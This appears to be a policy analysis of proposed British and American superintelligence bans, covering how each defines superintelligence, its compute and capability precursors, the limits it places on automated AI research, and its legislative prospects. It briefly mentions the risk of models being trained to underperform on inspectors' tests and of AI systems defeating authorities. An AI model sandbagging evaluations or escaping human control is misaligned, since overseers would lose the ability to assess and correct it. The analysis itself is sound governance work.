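| British ban, intentional development | Work designed to build a superintelligence begins | What the developers were trying to build |
| British ban, reckless development | Work creates a substantial risk of superintelligence | Better test scores on precursor skills, missing precautions or ignored warnings |
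| British ban on accelerants | Work on automating AI research begins | That AI systems influenced the direction of research without a person's prior approval |
| British ban on deployment | Someone uses a finished superintelligence | That the system could defeat the authorities |
| American ban | Someone attempts to build a superintelligence, or one exists | What the developer intended, or how the system compares with people |
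| American pause | Training reaches 10²⁵ operations | Records of the chips and the training run |

The definitions might apply to GPT-6 Astra, which is already in use. Under the American summary's wording, a prosecutor would have a reasonable case, because Astra does well at a broad range of tasks and scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness. If the law contains the words "surpasses" and "most fields", the prosecutor would also need an accepted list of fields and a sample of people to compare with Astra. If Astra fell outside the definition, OpenAI could keep selling it during the pause but could not improve it.

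Under the British definition, the break-in at Hugging Face would be strong evidence that OpenAI's agents could carry out cyberattacks independently. But having a precursor skill is not a crime, and hacking one company falls far short of defeating the army. In November 2026 a cyberattack forced Britain's Department for Work and Pensions to take some services offline. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that it was "enabled using AI tools", according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). A lawyer could argue that those tools had made part of the government ineffective. A court would probably not accept that this made the tools a superintelligence, but the draft does not specify how serious the damage must be.

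The Home Secretary could more easily act against a released model. If she reasonably believed that one of its precursor skills had reached, or was approaching, a level that put national security at risk, she could order the developer to restrict the model for up to six months, and could renew the order. She could do this even if the developer had broken no law, and the evidence would not have to meet the standard of a criminal trial.

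The American rule is simpler for a model still in training. A run planned to use 10²⁶ operations would reach the threshold a tenth of the way through, and the chip records would show when. The Standard's description leaves open whether the developer would break the law on reaching the threshold or earlier, by starting a run it intended to continue past it.

The British rule would depend on tests of the copies that engineers save during training. If a later copy was much better than an earlier one at breaking into computers, the court would presume a substantial risk. Inspectors could run their own tests and forbid the developer to watch them or keep the questions, which would make it harder to train a model to do badly. But the draft leaves it to experts to judge whether an improvement is "material", and it doesn't say what they should compare the model with. Every new model starts with random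 parameters and no skill, so even a weak model will have improved if they compare it with the start of its training.

The presumption could affect nearly every large general model. Ruan and colleagues found that models' scores on different tests tend to rise together. If hacking skill follows the same pattern, a developer could hardly build a better general model without materially improving a precursor skill. In practice, the British bill might then stop much the same work as the American pause, although it would let judges consider each case separately.

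The third test is a small project like those that worry Steven Byrnes, who expects superintelligence to come from a new learning algorithm that needs little compute. Suppose two researchers are using one graphics card to test such an algorithm on simple games. They use far fewer than 10²⁵ operations, so the pause does not apply. Their program can't hack or manipulate anyone, so it has no precursor skills, and they are not automating AI research.

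The developers' intentions could still make the project illegal. If they have told investors they are building a superintelligence, a British prosecutor could charge them at once, whatever their method, and an American prosecutor might charge them with an attempt. Their emails would be the main evidence. If they sincerely think they are improving game-playing programs, they would be very hard to convict under either bill until the program did something alarming. According to the Standard, the American bill would also restrict systems that could help create a superintelligence, but someone would first have to recognise that this program was one.

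### Whether precursors answer the objection

Katalina Hernandez, who writes on AI governance, objects that outcome-based definitions leave gaps and that nobody can test them until the system exists. Both bills are open to this criticism. Testers could not safely let a system try to overthrow a government, so a court would have to infer whether it could from weaker evidence, such as its success in simulated attacks. The bills' supporters think the first superintelligence could be the last thing people build, which makes Hernandez's objection especially serious.

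Supporters reply that a law naming techniques would soon be out of date, and that precursors serve as the early trigger. The first point is convincing. A list written in 2017 might have included self-play and omitted the transformer. One written in early 2024 might have barely covered reinforcement learning for language models, a few months before OpenAI released o1.

The three kinds of precursor would give very different amounts of warning, so the second half is only partly right. Officials could use registers of compute to see who was able to train a large model, but not what the model would learn. A precursor skill is also an outcome of training, so nobody can measure it until someone has trained a system. Testing for the skill can still give warning in time if the system is much weaker than a superintelligence and the skill grows gradually. It would give less protection against a method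 that produced little of interest for years and then improved very quickly.

Only the accelerant is something an inspector could find in a research plan. The draft prohibits research that AI systems carry out with "material autonomy". A system has this if it decides or materially influences the goals, designs or methods of the research, and no person specified or approved them before each important stage. A programmer could therefore keep using autocomplete, and a company could let a model run experiments that its staff had designed.

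But a company might comply by having an engineer click "approve" before every stage, without understanding what the model proposed. The draft disregards "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement for precursor skills, but has no equivalent wording for accelerants. This gap could matter a great deal, since the feedback between AI and AI research may be strong even when people take part.

The list of accelerants also has only one entry, included because many people already worry about it. The Home Secretary could add others, but only by predicting which research goals would make superintelligence more likely. In 2017 nobody would have had good reason to add better machine translation. The power to extend the list is useful only after experts have noticed a danger.

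The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (AGORA, 2025), a US bill, would have set up a federal programme to evaluate advanced AI systems, so that Congress had experimental results before it decided how to regulate them. Better tests would help prosecutors under either of the 2026 bills. But waiting for them only makes sense if one expects the tests to be ready before anyone builds a dangerous system.

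### The British bill in Parliament

Sobel introduced the bill under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets an MP outside the government make a short speech for a new law. He argues that ministers must treat superintelligence as a national security priority, and that delaying international talks increases the danger. The bill's offences would apply only where a substantial part of the work takes place in the United Kingdom, so an American company with no British operations could carry on as before. For this reason, the bill would also oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban.

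On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Burnham asking him to support the bill and to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to pursue a treaty. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that the signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, who once led the civil service.

The government answered that the bill was not the right approach. It was "exploring" narrower measures against risks to national security, according to Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*. In January, the government had told the House of Lords that both the definition of superintelligence and whether anyone could achieve it were still debated, and had pointed to the AI Security Institute's work on identifying new risks. Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) reproduces that answer. Uncertainty about the definition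 is a fair reason to hesitate over a crime that carries a life sentence, but a weaker reason to reject the bill's registers and inspections, which would give officials information they now lack.

The Commons had scheduled the bill's second reading, the first full debate on its principles, for 13 November. It apparently did not take place, since Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, describes a debate on 19 November as the first on the subject in the Commons chamber. Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, planned to call for binding rules on the most powerful systems and for restrictions on "runaway machine intelligence". A backbench debate does not change the law. Pinsent Masons notes that bills like Sobel's very rarely pass without government support and parliamentary time.

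Burnham came closer to Sobel's concerns on 30 November, when he told a committee of MPs that AI able to improve itself without human direction would be a tipping point. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* proposes an international agreement on four principles: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers and public benefit. The government also plans a cabinet committee on AI, which Burnham would chair. Self-improvement of this kind is the only accelerant that Sobel's bill names, but Burnham's four principles would not make it a crime.

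### The American bill in Congress

The American bill went to a committee in each chamber, and neither chamber has passed it. When Sanders and Casar introduced it, Republicans controlled Congress and the Los Angeles Times considered it unlikely to pass, although several employees of AI companies had endorsed it. Its prospects improved somewhat in November, when Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original sponsors, wants Democrats to put a pause and a ban on superintelligence at the top of their agenda from their first day in power.

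The new majority has not agreed on what to do about AI. Some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against creating a special AI panel because it would reduce their authority. The present Congress ends in early January 2027, and bills it has not passed by then will lapse, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce theirs.

President Trump would probably also veto it. One of his executive orders rules out requiring a licence before a company releases a new model, whereas the bill would require federal approval before deployment. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 members of the House if everyone votes, so the Democrats would need many Republicans to join them.
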